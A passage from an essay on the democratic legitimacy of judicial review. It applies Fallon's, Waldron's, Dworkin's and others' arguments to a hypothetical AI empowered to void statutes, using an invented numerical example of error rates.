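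The same point helps Fallon answer the objection that his argument would also justify a third veto, a fourth, or a requirement that every citizen consent. He replies that a sensible balance requires counting errors in both directions, and that an extra veto makes most sense when its holder has a distinctive perspective. In the invented example, adding the court after the accurate AI would catch about one more violation and strike down about 79 more good statutes, for a break-even ratio of about 76. Adding it after the AI with blind spots would catch about 13 more violations, for a ratio of 6.3. Both calculations assume that the court still catches 70% of the violations the AI missed.

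### How legislators and litigants change the numbers

So far the example has held the legislature's behaviour fixed. In 1893 the American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer objected that judicial review makes legislators less willing to think seriously about rights themselves. Fallon sets this aside because he and Waldron both assume a conscientious legislature. He adds that if a legislature did not take rights seriously, abolishing review in the hope of changing that would be imprudent.

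Thayer's objection is harder to set aside for an AI, because legislators who believed the AI was nearly always right would have less reason to check their own bills. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes the same problem in organisations and calls it "informational free riding". Each reviewer of a document assumes that someone else will read it carefully, so nobody does, and the result is worse than if there had been only one reviewer.

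If legislators stopped checking and passed all 100 of the bad bills, a court that caught 70% would leave 30 violations standing, as many as a careful legislature would leave with no review. It would also strike down 81 good statutes. An AI that caught 95% would leave five violations, which is more than the 1.5 it would leave if legislators stayed careful, but far fewer than 30. A reviewer that really is this accurate can therefore make up for much of the legislators' carelessness.

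Review also affects elections. Fox and Stephenson (2010), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Failure*, use a formal model in which politicians act as agents of the voters. They find that judges may rescue politicians from the consequences of ill-advised policies, which encourages such policies, or may alert voters to unjustified government action. An AI could do either, so the number of bad statutes might not stay at 30.

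The example also simplifies by having the court review every statute. The Federal Convention of 1787 considered a Council of Revision that would have examined bills before they took effect, but Harrison (2026) notes that the new government got a Supreme Court and no such council. American courts wait for litigants to bring cases, and people are more likely to challenge a law that wrongs them. Suppose litigants challenge 24 of the 30 bad statutes but only 81 of the 810 good ones. With the same error rates, the court catches about 17 violations and wrongly strikes down about eight good statutes, and its break-even ratio falls from 3.9 to about 0.5.

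That figure is too favourable to the court, because the good statutes that people challenge are probably the most doubtful ones. If the court wrongly struck down 30% of them, the ratio would be about 1.4. Even so, litigation helps separate bad statutes from good ones, and an AI that reviewed every statute wouldn't have that help.

### Rights on both sides

Fallon's argument does not cover every dispute about rights. A legislature may ban hate speech because it thinks minorities cannot otherwise enjoy equal protection, while opponents say the ban violates free speech. Or it may exempt religious employers from a general rule, while others say the exemption makes them support a religion they do not share. If both sides claim a fundamental right, overenforcing one right means underenforcing the other, so a preference for overenforcement does not help to choose between them.

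Fallon has assumed that courts are no more accurate than legislatures, so he concludes that there is no good reason for judicial review in such cases. He says the same about laws that protect one group's rights without threatening anyone else's. But it is often unclear whether two rights conflict, and a court that declined to rule because both claims were reasonable would first have to decide which claims are reasonable. He tentatively advises courts to settle this at the start, and either stop there or leave the last word to the legislature.

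An accurate AI would undermine Fallon's reason for staying out of these disputes. If wrongly upholding a law and wrongly striking it down both violate someone's rights, the errors are roughly equal in kind and *w* is about one. The accurate AI passes that test at 0.57, while the court, at 3.9, and the AI with blind spots, at 1.35, fail it. So the outcome-based case for an accurate AI extends to hate speech and other conflicts that he would mostly leave to legislatures. But this holds only if the AI's error rates are that low in these disputes, which have no agreed answers to test it on.

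### Violations by private people

Tushnet (2010), in *How Different are Waldron's and Fallon's Core Cases*, focuses on the premise that legislative action is more likely to violate rights than inaction, which he calls a "libertarian presupposition". The premise implies that private violations are less serious or less widespread than legislative ones, and he questions whether they are. An employer who refuses to hire members of a minority, or a husband who beats his wife, may do as much harm as a bad statute, and their victims need the legislature to act.

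Fallon had already raised some of the difficult cases. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not forbid slavery in the federal territories. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Fallon also discusses Ran Hirschl's study of the bills of rights that Israel, Canada, South Africa and New Zealand had recently introduced. Hirschl found that courts there had strengthened privacy and freedom of expression but had done little to reduce economic inequality, and had sometimes obstructed laws meant to reduce it.

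Fallon accepts that the answer depends on what injustices a society already has and who is likely to correct them. He still thinks it reasonable to presume that legislation is the greater danger in most Western liberal democracies. He adds that ordinary economic regulation seldom threatens a fundamental right, so courts following his approach could leave it alone. This reply depends on judges recognising that limit, and the judges in *Lochner* believed they were protecting a constitutional liberty.

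The invented example shows how much Tushnet's objection matters. Suppose a tenth of the 810 good statutes protect people from private violations of their rights. The court wrongly strikes down about eight of these, and each mistake leaves people exposed to a violation, so it should count as heavily as an underenforcement. The court's break-even ratio then rises from 3.9 to about 5.7. If more than about 26% of the good statutes protected people in this way, the court would expose people to more violations than it prevented, and no value of *w* could justify its veto.

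This version of the objection largely fails against the accurate AI. Even if all 810 good statutes were protective, the AI would wrongly strike down about 16 of them and correctly strike down 28 or 29 bad ones. Accuracy does not help when rights are violated because the legislature has passed no law, since an AI that can only void statutes cannot require Parliament to outlaw discrimination by landlords. In the example, even a perfect AI would prevent only the 30 violations that come from statutes, however many others there were.

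Tushnet also thinks that Fallon and Waldron are closer than they appear, because both qualify their arguments so heavily. If Tushnet is right, neither offers much support for a general power over legislation.

### Whether the errors can be counted at all

The Canadian legal theorist Allan Hutchinson, in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review* (2008), denies that anyone can count errors about rights in this way. Comparing the results of two institutions requires a standard for good results that is independent of both, and he thinks no such standard exists in a democracy. In his view, people work out what their rights are through democratic argument, and no expert has access to a moral truth outside it. If he is right, it makes no sense to say, until citizens have settled the matter, that 30 of the 840 statutes violate rights, and all outcome-related reasons rest on process-related ones.

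Hutchinson denies that this makes him a relativist. He can call some views about rights better than others, because only some withstand open democratic debate. He also treats any consensus as temporary, so a democracy can later decide that one of its statutes was wrong.

Fallon answers part of this by saying that his argument does not require objective moral truth. Someone can doubt that morality has any ultimate foundation and still be convinced that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. The same person can believe that violating a right is worse than protecting one too generously, and support a second veto for that reason.

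This answer works better for Fallon's court than for an accurate AI. A citizen can support a second veto as a precaution based only on her own conviction about which mistakes are worse. But to accept that the AI catches 95% of violations, she needs a standard for what counts as a violation, and Hutchinson argues that her fellow citizens need not share hers. The AI's supporters no longer need citizens to agree about *w*, but they depend more on agreement about the AI's accuracy.

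Hutchinson's own proposals weaken his objection, though. He wants democratic institutions to free people, as far as practicable, from economic, social and cultural oppression. That is a standard for judging results, and a legislature could fail it even after a fair and open debate. If citizens can recognise such failures, they can count errors at least roughly.

He also agrees with Fallon that legislatures should not be all-powerful, and he favors several veto points. But he would give them to bodies of non-lawyers that represent citizens and answer to them, and he would strengthen local government. He objects to courts as a second veto because judges are an elite whom the public does not control. The same objection would apply to a reviewing AI, even if it made fewer mistakes.

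## Asking whether a correct override costs democracy anything: Dworkin's argument

Hutchinson's complaint about judges whom the public does not control applies even when those judges are right about the rights in question. Many defenders of judicial review agree that every override takes something from democracy but argue that the loss is worth accepting. In the introduction to *Freedom's Law* (1996), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued instead that democracy loses nothing when a court correctly strikes down a statute that breaches the conditions that make majority rule democratic. If he was right, and if his argument also applies to a machine, legislators would have no democratic loss to weigh against at least some of an accurate AI's overrides.

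### The moral reading

Dworkin held separate views on how to interpret a constitution and on who may have the last word on it. Bills of rights contain abstract phrases, such as the American guarantee of "equal protection of the laws" and the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". According to Dworkin's view of interpretation, the moral reading, these phrases state moral principles, so anyone who applies them has to judge what the principles require. He meant this to include lawyers and citizens as well as judges, as The New York Review noted after his death.

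In *Freedom's Politics*, Bassham (1997) sets out Dworkin's reasons. One is the breadth of the wording, and another is how people give general instructions. A father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly has some examples in mind, but he wants them to avoid whatever really is unfair. If a child later convinces him that something he had thought fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. Dworkin believed that the framers of the US Constitution wrote in the same spirit. American courts already reason this way. They protect flag burning because the government may not ban an idea merely for being offensive, and they derive that rule from the general guarantee of free speech.

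Interpreters who follow the moral reading must also consider past decisions. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* gives the example of a ban on physician-assisted suicide. The Constitution bars states from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law, and earlier rulings used this clause to protect some very private choices, such as living with relatives. A judge who follows Dworkin asks which principle makes best sense of those rulings. Answering takes moral judgment, but a principle that fitted none of the rulings would be a bad answer. Bassham finds the general idea convincing, but he thinks Dworkin's arguments do not support the stronger version Dworkin needed for his liberal conclusions about abortion and other disputes.

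The moral reading does not settle who should decide. Learned Hand, an American judge for whom Dworkin clerked, allowed that this reading might correctly describe what some clauses mean, but still held that judges should accept the elected branches' interpretation of them. According to The New Republic's *Earl Warren Is Dead*, Hand wrote that he would find it "most irksome" to be ruled by "a bevy of nine Platonic Guardians".

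If anything, the moral reading makes Hand's worry more serious, because it would matter less who applied a bill of rights if the job were purely technical. Times Higher Education's *Scourge of the literal tendency* describes the objection that the moral reading gives an unrepresentative elite a moral standing that nobody else has. Dworkin therefore needed a separate argument for letting judges apply the moral reading.

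### The majoritarian premise

Dworkin's argument begins with what he called the majoritarian premise. Bruno quotes his definition in a course handout on *Freedom's Law*: on important matters, political procedures should produce the decision that most citizens favour, or would favour if they had enough information and time to think. People who accept this premise can still support judicial review, but they have to count it as a loss to democracy whenever a court defeats the majority's considered will.

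Dworkin rejected the premise but did not object to majority voting itself. He thought a majority decision has no automatic moral advantage over other kinds of decision unless certain conditions are met.

An earlier lecture explains why he did not think the majority's will was valuable in itself. Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), considered two reasons for thinking that it is. One is that majorities are more likely to be right. This is plausible when the right answer depends on what people want, as when a town chooses between a baseball stadium and an ice rink. But the number of people who support capital punishment is no evidence that it is just. (Under the conditions of the jury theorem, it could be.)

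The other reason is that majority rule might be the only way to give everyone equal political power. Dworkin replied that no representative government does this, since a senator's vote on a bill has far more effect than any citizen's vote in an election. He also did not think everyone should have equal influence over other people's opinions. Some people are persuasive because they have studied a subject or led admirable lives, and he saw no reason to limit their influence. A billionaire's influence is objectionable, but he thought this was because wealth is unjustly distributed.

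### A part, a stake and independence

Dworkin's alternative depends on a distinction between two ways groups act. When currency traders drive up the price of the yen, each trader acts alone, and the group's action is just the sum of their individual actions. When an orchestra plays a symphony, each musician intends to contribute to a joint performance and shares in its success or failure. Dworkin thought democracy should resemble the orchestra, with citizens acting as partners who share responsibility for what their government does. In *Freedom's Law* he defined democracy as government through institutions that treat all members of the community "with equal concern and respect".

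A government can expect people to share responsibility for its decisions only if they are really members of the community. Many Germans, including some who opposed Hitler, feel responsible for what their country did under him, but it would be perverse to expect German Jews to feel that way. Dworkin gave three conditions for membership.

The first is that each citizen has a part in collective decisions. That part must be able to make a difference, and the state may not limit it because of assumptions about the citizen's worth or ability. This is why democracies give each adult one vote and protect political speech.

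Each citizen must also have a stake, which means that collective decisions must show equal concern for everyone's interests. A community meets this condition if it sincerely follows a theory of equal concern, even a mistaken one. For example, a community that sincerely follows a utilitarian theory that Dworkin considered mistaken still meets it, even though many of its decisions are unjust. But a country is not a democracy if its majority takes everything for itself and ignores a racial minority.

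Finally, citizens need independence from the collective. A government may prohibit harmful conduct and try to persuade people, but it may not dictate what they think about moral questions or use hidden methods to shape their beliefs. Dworkin concluded that democracy requires religious freedom and some tolerance of unpopular sexual morality.

### Why a correct override costs nothing

Suppose a legislature bans flag burning and a court strikes down the ban. Waldron uses this example of Dworkin's in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of *Law and Disagreement* (1999), to explain Dworkin's argument that whether democracy has lost anything depends on whether the court was right. If the ban violated a right that democracy requires, the country is more democratic without it. Democracy also loses nothing when the court overrides the majority in this case, because a majority's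 decision has no special authority when it breaches the conditions that give majority decisions their authority.

Dworkin accepted that a mistaken court ruling harms democracy, but he thought it does no more harm than an equally mistaken legislative decision that nobody corrects.

Because Dworkin treated the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful, he concluded that a country should choose its institutions by their results, favoring those most likely to give correct answers about the conditions of democracy and to secure stable compliance with those conditions. In some countries this may be the legislature, so democracy neither requires nor forbids judicial review. Dworkin believed that judicial review had made the United States more just. Waldron replies that this is very hard to check, because nobody knows how the struggle against segregation would have gone without it.

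Dworkin did not claim that good results always make up for bypassing the voters. He accepted that if experts could overrule any law they thought unjust, and always replaced unfair income taxes with fairer ones, there would still be a loss of self-government that no improvement in the taxes could remove.

### Waldron's replies

Waldron thinks Dworkin's concession about taxes also applies to decisions about democracy. He imagines that British politicians cannot agree on whether to adopt proportional representation, so the Queen loses patience and imposes it, and that her choice makes elections more democratic. New Zealand settled the same question with two referendums, about a year apart, after careful public debate. Waldron says the Queen's way of settling it would be less democratic than New Zealand's, even though she got the answer right.

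Waldron also gives a version of the argument without a monarch. It applies equally to a court or an AI set up by law, even if one objects that the Queen is an unfair example because, unlike them, she inherited her position and seized a power she did not have. When a community has to decide something, any member may reasonably ask to take part on equal terms. There may be good reasons to refuse, but it would be absurd to refuse because the question is about democracy. Waldron grants that a correct ruling brings a democratic gain to set against the loss, but he insists that the loss remains. When a legislature gets the question wrong, citizens can at least say that the mistake was their own.

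Waldron also replies that people disagree about what the conditions of democracy are. A libertarian and a social democrat who both choose institutions by their results will choose different ones, because they want different results. Each citizen can therefore use Dworkin's test to decide which institution to prefer, but the test does not give citizens a way to choose one together.

Dworkin objected to the idea that a vote should settle such disagreements. As Boston Review reports, he pointed out that a purely procedural view of democracy cannot provide a procedure for checking whether its own conditions have been met. For example, some people think a ban on racist speech makes public debate fair, and others think it makes debate unfair. A debate and a vote cannot settle which side is right, because the result is only as fair as the debate that produced it.

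Waldron accepts that a majority vote cannot always establish the legitimacy of majority rule. A vote among men, for example, cannot legitimately decide whether women should have the vote. But he denies that a king or a court therefore has the right to decide. If a society treats some of its members with contempt, every institution that claims to speak for that society has a legitimacy problem. He adds that this problem does not arise when everyone already has a certain right and a majority votes to abolish it, because even the right's supporters must agree that the vote took place under fair conditions.

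Critics of majority rule also object that the majority is judging its own case. Waldron replies that Supreme Court justices also judge their own case, because they have the same rights they define for everyone else. Only an outsider could avoid this. A reviewing AI with no rights of its own would be an outsider, which seems to give it an advantage over both judges and voters. But the advantage is limited, because any institution with the last word, including the AI, has to rule on whether its own view is acceptable.

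Waldron's argument that democracy loses something in a correct override seems stronger than Dworkin's argument that it loses nothing. Dworkin shows that a majority vote cannot always settle what democracy requires, but this does not show that citizens lose nothing when somebody else settles it. Bassham similarly says that Dworkin poses a false choice between two conceptions of democracy. Someone could believe that democracy requires both equal concern for everyone and an equal say in disputed decisions. On that view, a correct override may greatly advance equal concern while somewhat reducing citizens' equal say.

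### What legislatures add

Waldron's objection relies on the value of an equal say, which Dworkin had reasons to doubt. Dworkin held that we understand a practice by finding the values that make the best sense of it. In *Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy*, Latham (2018) accepts this method but argues that Dworkin applied it only to voting, which he took to express citizens' equality. Dworkin treated legislatures merely as useful tools, better than popular assemblies at protecting rights from swings in public opinion.

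Latham thinks that legislatures are also valuable because they give citizens a shared place to argue. In a self-governing community, the laws should answer to opinions that people have formed by arguing with one another, not just to a count of the views they already hold. A legislature is well suited to this because its members are numerous, have different backgrounds and need no particular expertise. He notes that people in Britain protest outside Parliament rather than the responsible ministry, even though Parliament very rarely makes significant changes to government bills. He takes this as evidence that they see Parliament as the centre of political life.

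Dworkin argued that judicial review lets citizens take part in politics through moral argument, which he thought was often closer to their moral lives than voting. Latham replies that citizens in court have to argue in the language of constitutional law, and usually need a lawyer. Latham adds that they appear as individuals making claims against the community, whereas self-government requires them to act together.

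If Latham is right, democracy can lose something even when an override is correct, and Dworkin cannot dismiss that claim as a prejudice in favour of majorities. How much it loses depends on how closely the legislature resembles Latham's ideal, and he admits that real legislatures often fall short. He concludes only that the case for judicial review is less clear than Dworkin thought.

### Applying the argument to an AI

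Dworkin's test for choosing an institution seems to allow a machine, because it does not require the institution to be human or elected. He said that democratic accountability did not matter if courts gave better answers. By this test, an AI that judged the conditions of democracy more accurately than any legislature or court would be the best choice, provided that it could also secure stable compliance. It might not, because officials who disagree with its rulings may refuse to carry them out.

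Dworkin's comparison with an orchestra is a greater difficulty for AI review. He said that an orchestra is not normally a democracy, because an outsider gives the conductor power over the players on the basis of special talent, and that democracy cannot be like that. An AI that reviewed statutes because it was better at moral judgment would look very much like such a conductor.

According to Latham, the comparison to a conductor does not fit judges, because the public associates them with impartiality and legal training, not general superiority. Supporters of the AI cannot defend it this way, because its superior judgment is their only reason for giving it the power. Replying that the AI would not rank any citizen above another does not help them, since a conductor does not rank the players either. A better reply is that a conductor directs the whole performance, while the AI could only void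 statutes and would leave the legislature to write new ones. This reply becomes weaker the more statutes the AI voids.

### Laws outside the argument

Even if Dworkin was right that some overrides do democracy no harm, his argument covers only statutes that breach the conditions of democracy. The British ban on voting by prisoners is an obvious candidate, but it qualifies only if prisoners keep their claim to take part in elections. Dworkin described the presumption of innocence as a presumption that an accused person is still a member of the community, which leaves open whether a convicted person is. The answer may also differ between countries. Latham notes that American bans on voting by felons disproportionately affect African Americans, which, given the country's history of racism, raises the suspicion that others do not fully accept them as equals.

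Suppose instead that a statute pays people slightly less than the market price when the government takes their land for a railway, and the AI correctly finds that this violates their right to fair compensation. The owners can still vote and speak freely, and the legislature considered their interests in good faith, so the violation doesn't make the country less democratic. Voiding the statute would therefore involve the same kind of loss to democracy that Dworkin accepted in the case of the tax experts.

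Dworkin's conditions cover many subjects, including religion, racial discrimination and some rules of criminal procedure. In the 1990 lecture he argued that they also count against complete bans on abortion. But in the same lecture he said that courts should step in when a decision reflects prejudice or partisanship, and should not disturb one that reflects a good-faith attempt to show equal concern for everyone.

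This matters a great deal in the society Waldron describes, where most people are committed to rights but disagree about what those rights require. Many of the mistaken statutes in that society would come from sincere errors about equal concern, and would not breach the condition that every citizen has a stake. An AI might be right that such a statute violates someone's rights, but there would still be no basis for claiming that overriding it does democracy no harm.

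### Mistaken overrides

Dworkin's argument also applies only to correct rulings, and even a very accurate AI can make many mistaken ones. In the invented example of 840 statutes, 16.2 of the accurate AI's 44.7 overrides (about 36%) were mistakes, compared with 79% of the court's.

Dworkin's argument would cover an even smaller share of the AI's overrides if many of the statutes did not concern the conditions of democracy. If only a third of the correct overrides concerned those conditions, for example, the argument would cover 9.5 of all 44.7 overrides, or about 21%.

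Citizens would disagree about which overrides were correct, so they would not know which ones had harmed democracy. A legislator therefore cannot promise them that the power itself would do democracy no harm. At most, she can say that the AI would make fewer mistakes about democracy than the legislature makes alone. On Dworkin's view that is enough to justify the power, because he counted a reviewer's mistakes and a legislature's mistakes equally. Waldron would not count them equally, because only the legislature's mistakes are the citizens' own.

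### Arguments that citizens can answer

Under the moral reading, Dworkin expected judges to form a view about which principle justifies past decisions and to defend it with reasons that others can examine. An AI that only announced correct verdicts would not do this. Dworkin also believed that judicial review improves public debate by making people argue about principle. His example was the American debate after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion.

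The moral reading does not require a human interpreter. An AI could publish its reasons, apply the same principle in later cases, and answer citizens' objections in ordinary language, which would remove one of the barriers that Latham sees in courts. But a well-written opinion does not prove that the AI based its ruling on the reasons given. The models in Coan and Surden's test also wrote fluently, yet they reversed all their answers when given standard counterarguments. To meet Dworkin's expectations, an AI would have to change its rulings in response to good objections but not bad ones.

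Waldron doubts that judicial review improves public debate even when the judges are human. In his experience, people in Britain and New Zealand, where legislatures decide the question of abortion, discuss it at least as well as Americans do. He also thinks debate among people who are about to make a decision differs from speculation about what a court will do.

An AI with a reputation for accuracy could make this problem worse, because people would have less reason to argue with it or form their own opinions. This would not breach Dworkin's independence condition as long as the government let everyone disagree openly. But he wanted each citizen to judge for themselves whether the country was acting well, as each musician in a good orchestra judges the performance. People who simply adopted the AI's moral conclusions would no longer do this, even if every conclusion was correct.

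## Setting out what citizens can claim from the procedure

Waldron's replies to Dworkin assume that citizens are entitled to an equal say in deciding disputed questions of rights. This participation claim needs its own argument, because losing a say wrongs people only if they were entitled to it. Philosophers have offered several arguments for the claim, and others have rejected them all. Nearly all of this debate concerns human legislators and judges.

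### A citizen who has lost

Waldron imagines a citizen who disagrees with a decision about rights but has to obey it. If a legislature made the decision, she can ask why some five hundred people should decide a matter that affects her and a quarter of a billion others. She can also ask why, even if they should decide it, the members who agreed with her didn't count for more.

The answer to "why these people?" is that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them. The answer to her other question is that majority voting favours neither side in advance, and gives each opinion as much weight as it can have while every other opinion has the same. Waldron cites a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. When there are two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result (a win or a tie) and meets three conditions:

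- Exchanging ballots between voters never changes the result.
- Exchanging the names of the options exchanges the result, so neither option has a head start.
- If the options are tied and one voter changes sides, the side she joins wins.

Giving graduates two votes each would break the first condition. Requiring a two-thirds majority for change would break the second, because it favours the status quo.

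Citizens elect representatives by a version of majority voting, and the representatives then decide by majority vote. Waldron regards this as a reasonable approximation of a vote by all the citizens. But a law can pass with the support of little more than a quarter of the voters, if 500 members represent districts of equal size and turnout and the 251 who vote for it each won barely half the vote. Waldron replies that legitimacy requires reasonable rather than perfect fairness, and that citizens in his imagined society keep their electoral system under review.

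May's theorem also covers only choices between two options. Suppose a third of the House of Commons prefers a full ban on voting by prisoners, then a ban for sentences of four years or more, then no ban. Another third prefers the four-year rule, then no ban, then the full ban. The remaining third prefers no ban, then the full ban, then the four-year rule. Majorities of two thirds then prefer the full ban to the four-year rule, the four-year rule to no ban, and no ban to the full ban. The winner depends on the order of the votes, and a citizen who lost could fairly ask who chose that order.

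Waldron thinks legitimacy is partly comparative, so the legislature's answers to the citizen need not be perfect. If the US Supreme Court had made the decision, the citizen could ask why nine judges should settle it. A defender of the court can say that an elected president nominated them and elected senators confirmed them. Waldron calls this "staggeringly inadequate" compared with the answer a legislature can give, since legislators, unlike judges, regularly have to face the voters.

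The citizen can also ask why five judges should defeat four. Legislators have equal votes because they represent citizens who are entitled to equal treatment, but judges represent nobody. They take part because they are useful, so fairness does not explain why their votes should count equally. The jury theorem could be used instead, but it gives an outcome-related reason, and Waldron points out that it can also be used to defend legislatures, which are much larger.

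Defenders of courts also answer that judges only enforce a bill of rights that the people adopted. Waldron replies that its abstract phrases do not settle the disagreement. Some defenders compare the bill of rights to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, at his own request, so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Waldron thinks the comparison works for a society that fears a temporary loss of judgment, but not for one that has changed its mind about a difficult question.

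A third answer is that citizens who dislike a ruling can amend the bill of rights, and that if they don't amend it, they accept the ruling. But amendment usually requires more than a simple majority. If it requires two thirds, each supporter of the ruling cancels out two opponents. The citizen can ask why the ruling's supporters should have that advantage, and the only reason is that the court ruled first.

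Defenders of judicial review also describe litigation as a way for citizens to take part, alongside voting and lobbying. Waldron agrees that it is one, but notes that no principle of equality governs it. He thinks people tend to go to court when they want their opinions to have more weight than an election would give them.

Waldron's comparison favours the legislature only if two conditions hold. The electoral system must work reasonably well for the person complaining, which it did not for John Hirst, who had no vote. Courts must also have no clear advantage in judging rights. Waldron says that if one institution were clearly better at determining what rights people have, that "would weigh very heavily indeed" in its favour.

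### The right of rights

In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron calls participation "the right of rights", a phrase he takes from the English radical William Cobbett. He means that participation is especially suited to disputes about rights, not that it takes priority whenever it conflicts with another right. When people disagree about what rights they have, somebody has to decide, and he thinks they should decide themselves.

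His reason is that when we respect someone's rights, we already see her as able to make moral judgments and to consider other people's interests as well as her own. It would be strange then to think her unfit to help settle what rights people have. Waldron has written that it seems "something of an insult" to tell citizens that a small group of judges will settle these disagreements for them, as Kaufman and Runnels report in *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review* (2016).

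This is why Waldron objects to describing participation by its benefits. Dworkin had written that a vote confirms people's standing as equal members of the community and helps them identify with its decisions. Waldron says this sounds like a headmaster listing the advantages of giving pupils a school council. He argues that a citizen with no vote on a law she must obey is indignant at the exclusion itself, not at missing these benefits.

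Fallon denies that putting rights beyond the reach of an ordinary majority is always insulting. When people are still deciding whether to form a country together, some may reasonably refuse to join without guarantees. Whether taking a question away from voters insults them therefore depends on the society's reason for doing it. A society that wants a second check on its laws need not think badly of its citizens' judgment. That is harder to say of a society that chooses a reviewer because the reviewer judges better than its citizens do.

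Critics also fear that majorities will oppress minorities. Waldron answers by distinguishing the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote concerns. In disputes over abortion, for example, many women and many men are on each side. People who lose such a vote have not suffered tyranny merely because others disagreed with them. The danger arises when the two groups are the same, as when white legislators outvote black legislators on racial equality. Waldron thinks this will be unusual in a society where most people care about everyone's rights. Kaufman and Runnels call that assumption extremely optimistic.

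### Seeing that one is treated as an equal

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the participation claim on people's interests. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a society should treat everyone's interests as equally important, and that people should be able to see that it does. This is difficult because people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and their views tend to favour people like themselves. Many taxpayers may reasonably doubt that a tax system treats everyone as equals even when it does, but everyone can see whether they have an equal vote. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund 2019) summarises the view as holding that equal power over decisions publicly acknowledges that the political system gives everyone's interests equal regard.

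Waldron's argument concerns what people are owed as moral judges, so it would apply even if nobody could see how a society made its decisions. Because Christiano's argument depends on equal concern being visible, he has to show that no other institution could make it as visible. A court that explained its rulings clearly might do so for some people, but those who disagreed with its reasons could still suspect it of favouring someone else's interests.

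Christiano also argues that a majority has no authority to take away some citizens' votes or basic liberties, because doing so openly treats them as inferiors. His view therefore leaves some room for courts to override legislatures.

### Not having superiors

Niko Kolodny, another American philosopher, argues in *Rule Over None* (2014) that democracy matters because it helps people live together without some being subordinate to others. As Estlund summarizes it, the argument is that people have a right against broad social hierarchy, and undemocratic rule either is such a hierarchy or produces one, so people have a right against undemocratic rule.

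Estlund distinguishes power over a result from power over people, which helps to explain what kind of inequality this is. If a town votes on the names of its streets, a resident with two votes has more power over the result, but this hardly gives her power over her neighbours. If the town votes on speed limits, her extra vote does give her power over them, because the town will enforce the limit against them. Estlund calls democracy "symmetrical subjection" because everyone under its laws is subject to other people's decisions, but nobody has legal power over others that they do not also have over him.

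Judges who can void statutes have to obey the law like everyone else, but they have much more power over what it is. Kolodny does not object to every formal inequality of this kind. He looks for something further, such as its effects on people who share a social life. To use his argument against courts, someone would have to show that the judges' power makes citizens their social inferiors, which is doubtful for nine people who hold an office with limited powers. The argument seems stronger against a law that gives extra votes to millions of graduates, because everyone else would meet their official superiors at work and in the street.

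### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objects to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. He argues that knowing better than the rest of us does not by itself entitle someone to rule us. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but this does not entitle her to control his meals.

Rulers therefore need a further justification, and Estlund says it must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, he leaves open exactly which views qualify, but he rules out some objections, such as rejecting a constitution because it does not make the objector king or because it gives too much power to the fairies. A mistaken view can still qualify. Estlund says that someone who doubts that the pope has special moral knowledge has a qualified objection, even if the pope does have that knowledge.

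He tests this requirement on a moderate kind of epistocracy. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed that every adult should have a vote and better-educated people more than one. Estlund grants that a better-educated population would tend to rule more wisely. He still thinks people can reasonably doubt the benefits of giving educated citizens extra votes, because educated people might share some bias that outweighs the benefits of their education. For example, the people who sought education might be more racist than the rest, and remain so afterwards. Estlund considers this among the best reasons for rejecting the literacy tests that Southern US states once required of voters.

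Estlund objects to unequal power because its defenders cannot justify it to everyone with a qualified view. His requirement would allow it if they could, whereas Christiano and Kolodny object to the inequality itself.

Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, replies that the argument proves too much. People can also reasonably suspect that ordinary voters have biases that outweigh the benefits of including them, so Estlund's requirement would rule out democracy as well. Mulligan notes that the voters of Louisiana repeatedly elected politicians who supported racial segregation, and suggests that the state's university professors might have passed more just laws. (Those voters were not a democratic electorate in the full sense, since Louisiana kept most of its black citizens from voting.)

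To answer Mulligan, Estlund must explain why democracy faces a lower burden of justification. One possible reason is that equal votes do not require anyone to accept that other citizens are wiser. But the losing side still has to obey the result, and equality alone may not persuade them that they should. Estlund himself doubts that equality is enough without some evidence that democracy makes good decisions.

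His 2019 paper extends this doubt with the example of children. Almost everyone agrees that young children should not vote, and the obvious reason is that they would vote badly. So the right not to be subject to other people's unequal power seems to have a limit that depends on competence. We accept a similar limit on the right to run one's own life, since parents may stop a child from making a serious mistake. If anything, the limit should matter more in politics, because a bad vote affects other people.

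Estlund thinks that anyone who defends equal power has to explain why the competence required for voting should be as low as it is now, though he does not conclude that epistocracy is justified. He asks both Kolodny and himself why it is so important to avoid hierarchy, or to satisfy every qualified view, if the alternative would produce much more just laws.

### The view that power needs good results

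The American philosopher Richard Arneson thinks the participation claim starts from a false premise. He argues that voting is a way of exercising power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power except to the extent that granting it produces the best results. On this view, the citizen who asks why she has no say is asking for control over her neighbours, and she needs to show that they would be better off if she had it.

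A follower of Arneson could explain Waldron's example of the parent on the bus in the same way. On this account, the parent has authority because children generally do better when their parents bring them up without interference from strangers. The parent decides even when the stranger would judge better, because letting strangers intervene whenever they thought they knew better would harm children overall. A parent who judged badly enough would lose that authority.

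Arneson's view is hard to accept when the improvement is small. Suppose a country could avoid one unjust statute every century by taking the vote away from a single town, chosen because its residents tend to vote badly. Most people would think the residents have a complaint. Arneson could reply that humiliating them is itself a bad result, which the country should count. But the residents would object even if they had never felt humiliated. He has to show either that they would be wrong to object or that their complaint is really about results.

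Joseph Raz reaches a similar position from a general theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his service conception, authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. An authority is normally legitimate for a person if she would act better by following its instructions than by relying on her own judgment. For example, a hiker is more likely to get home safely if she obeys a mountain guide. She should then let the guide's instructions replace her own opinion about the path, because she would lose the benefit if she reconsidered each one.

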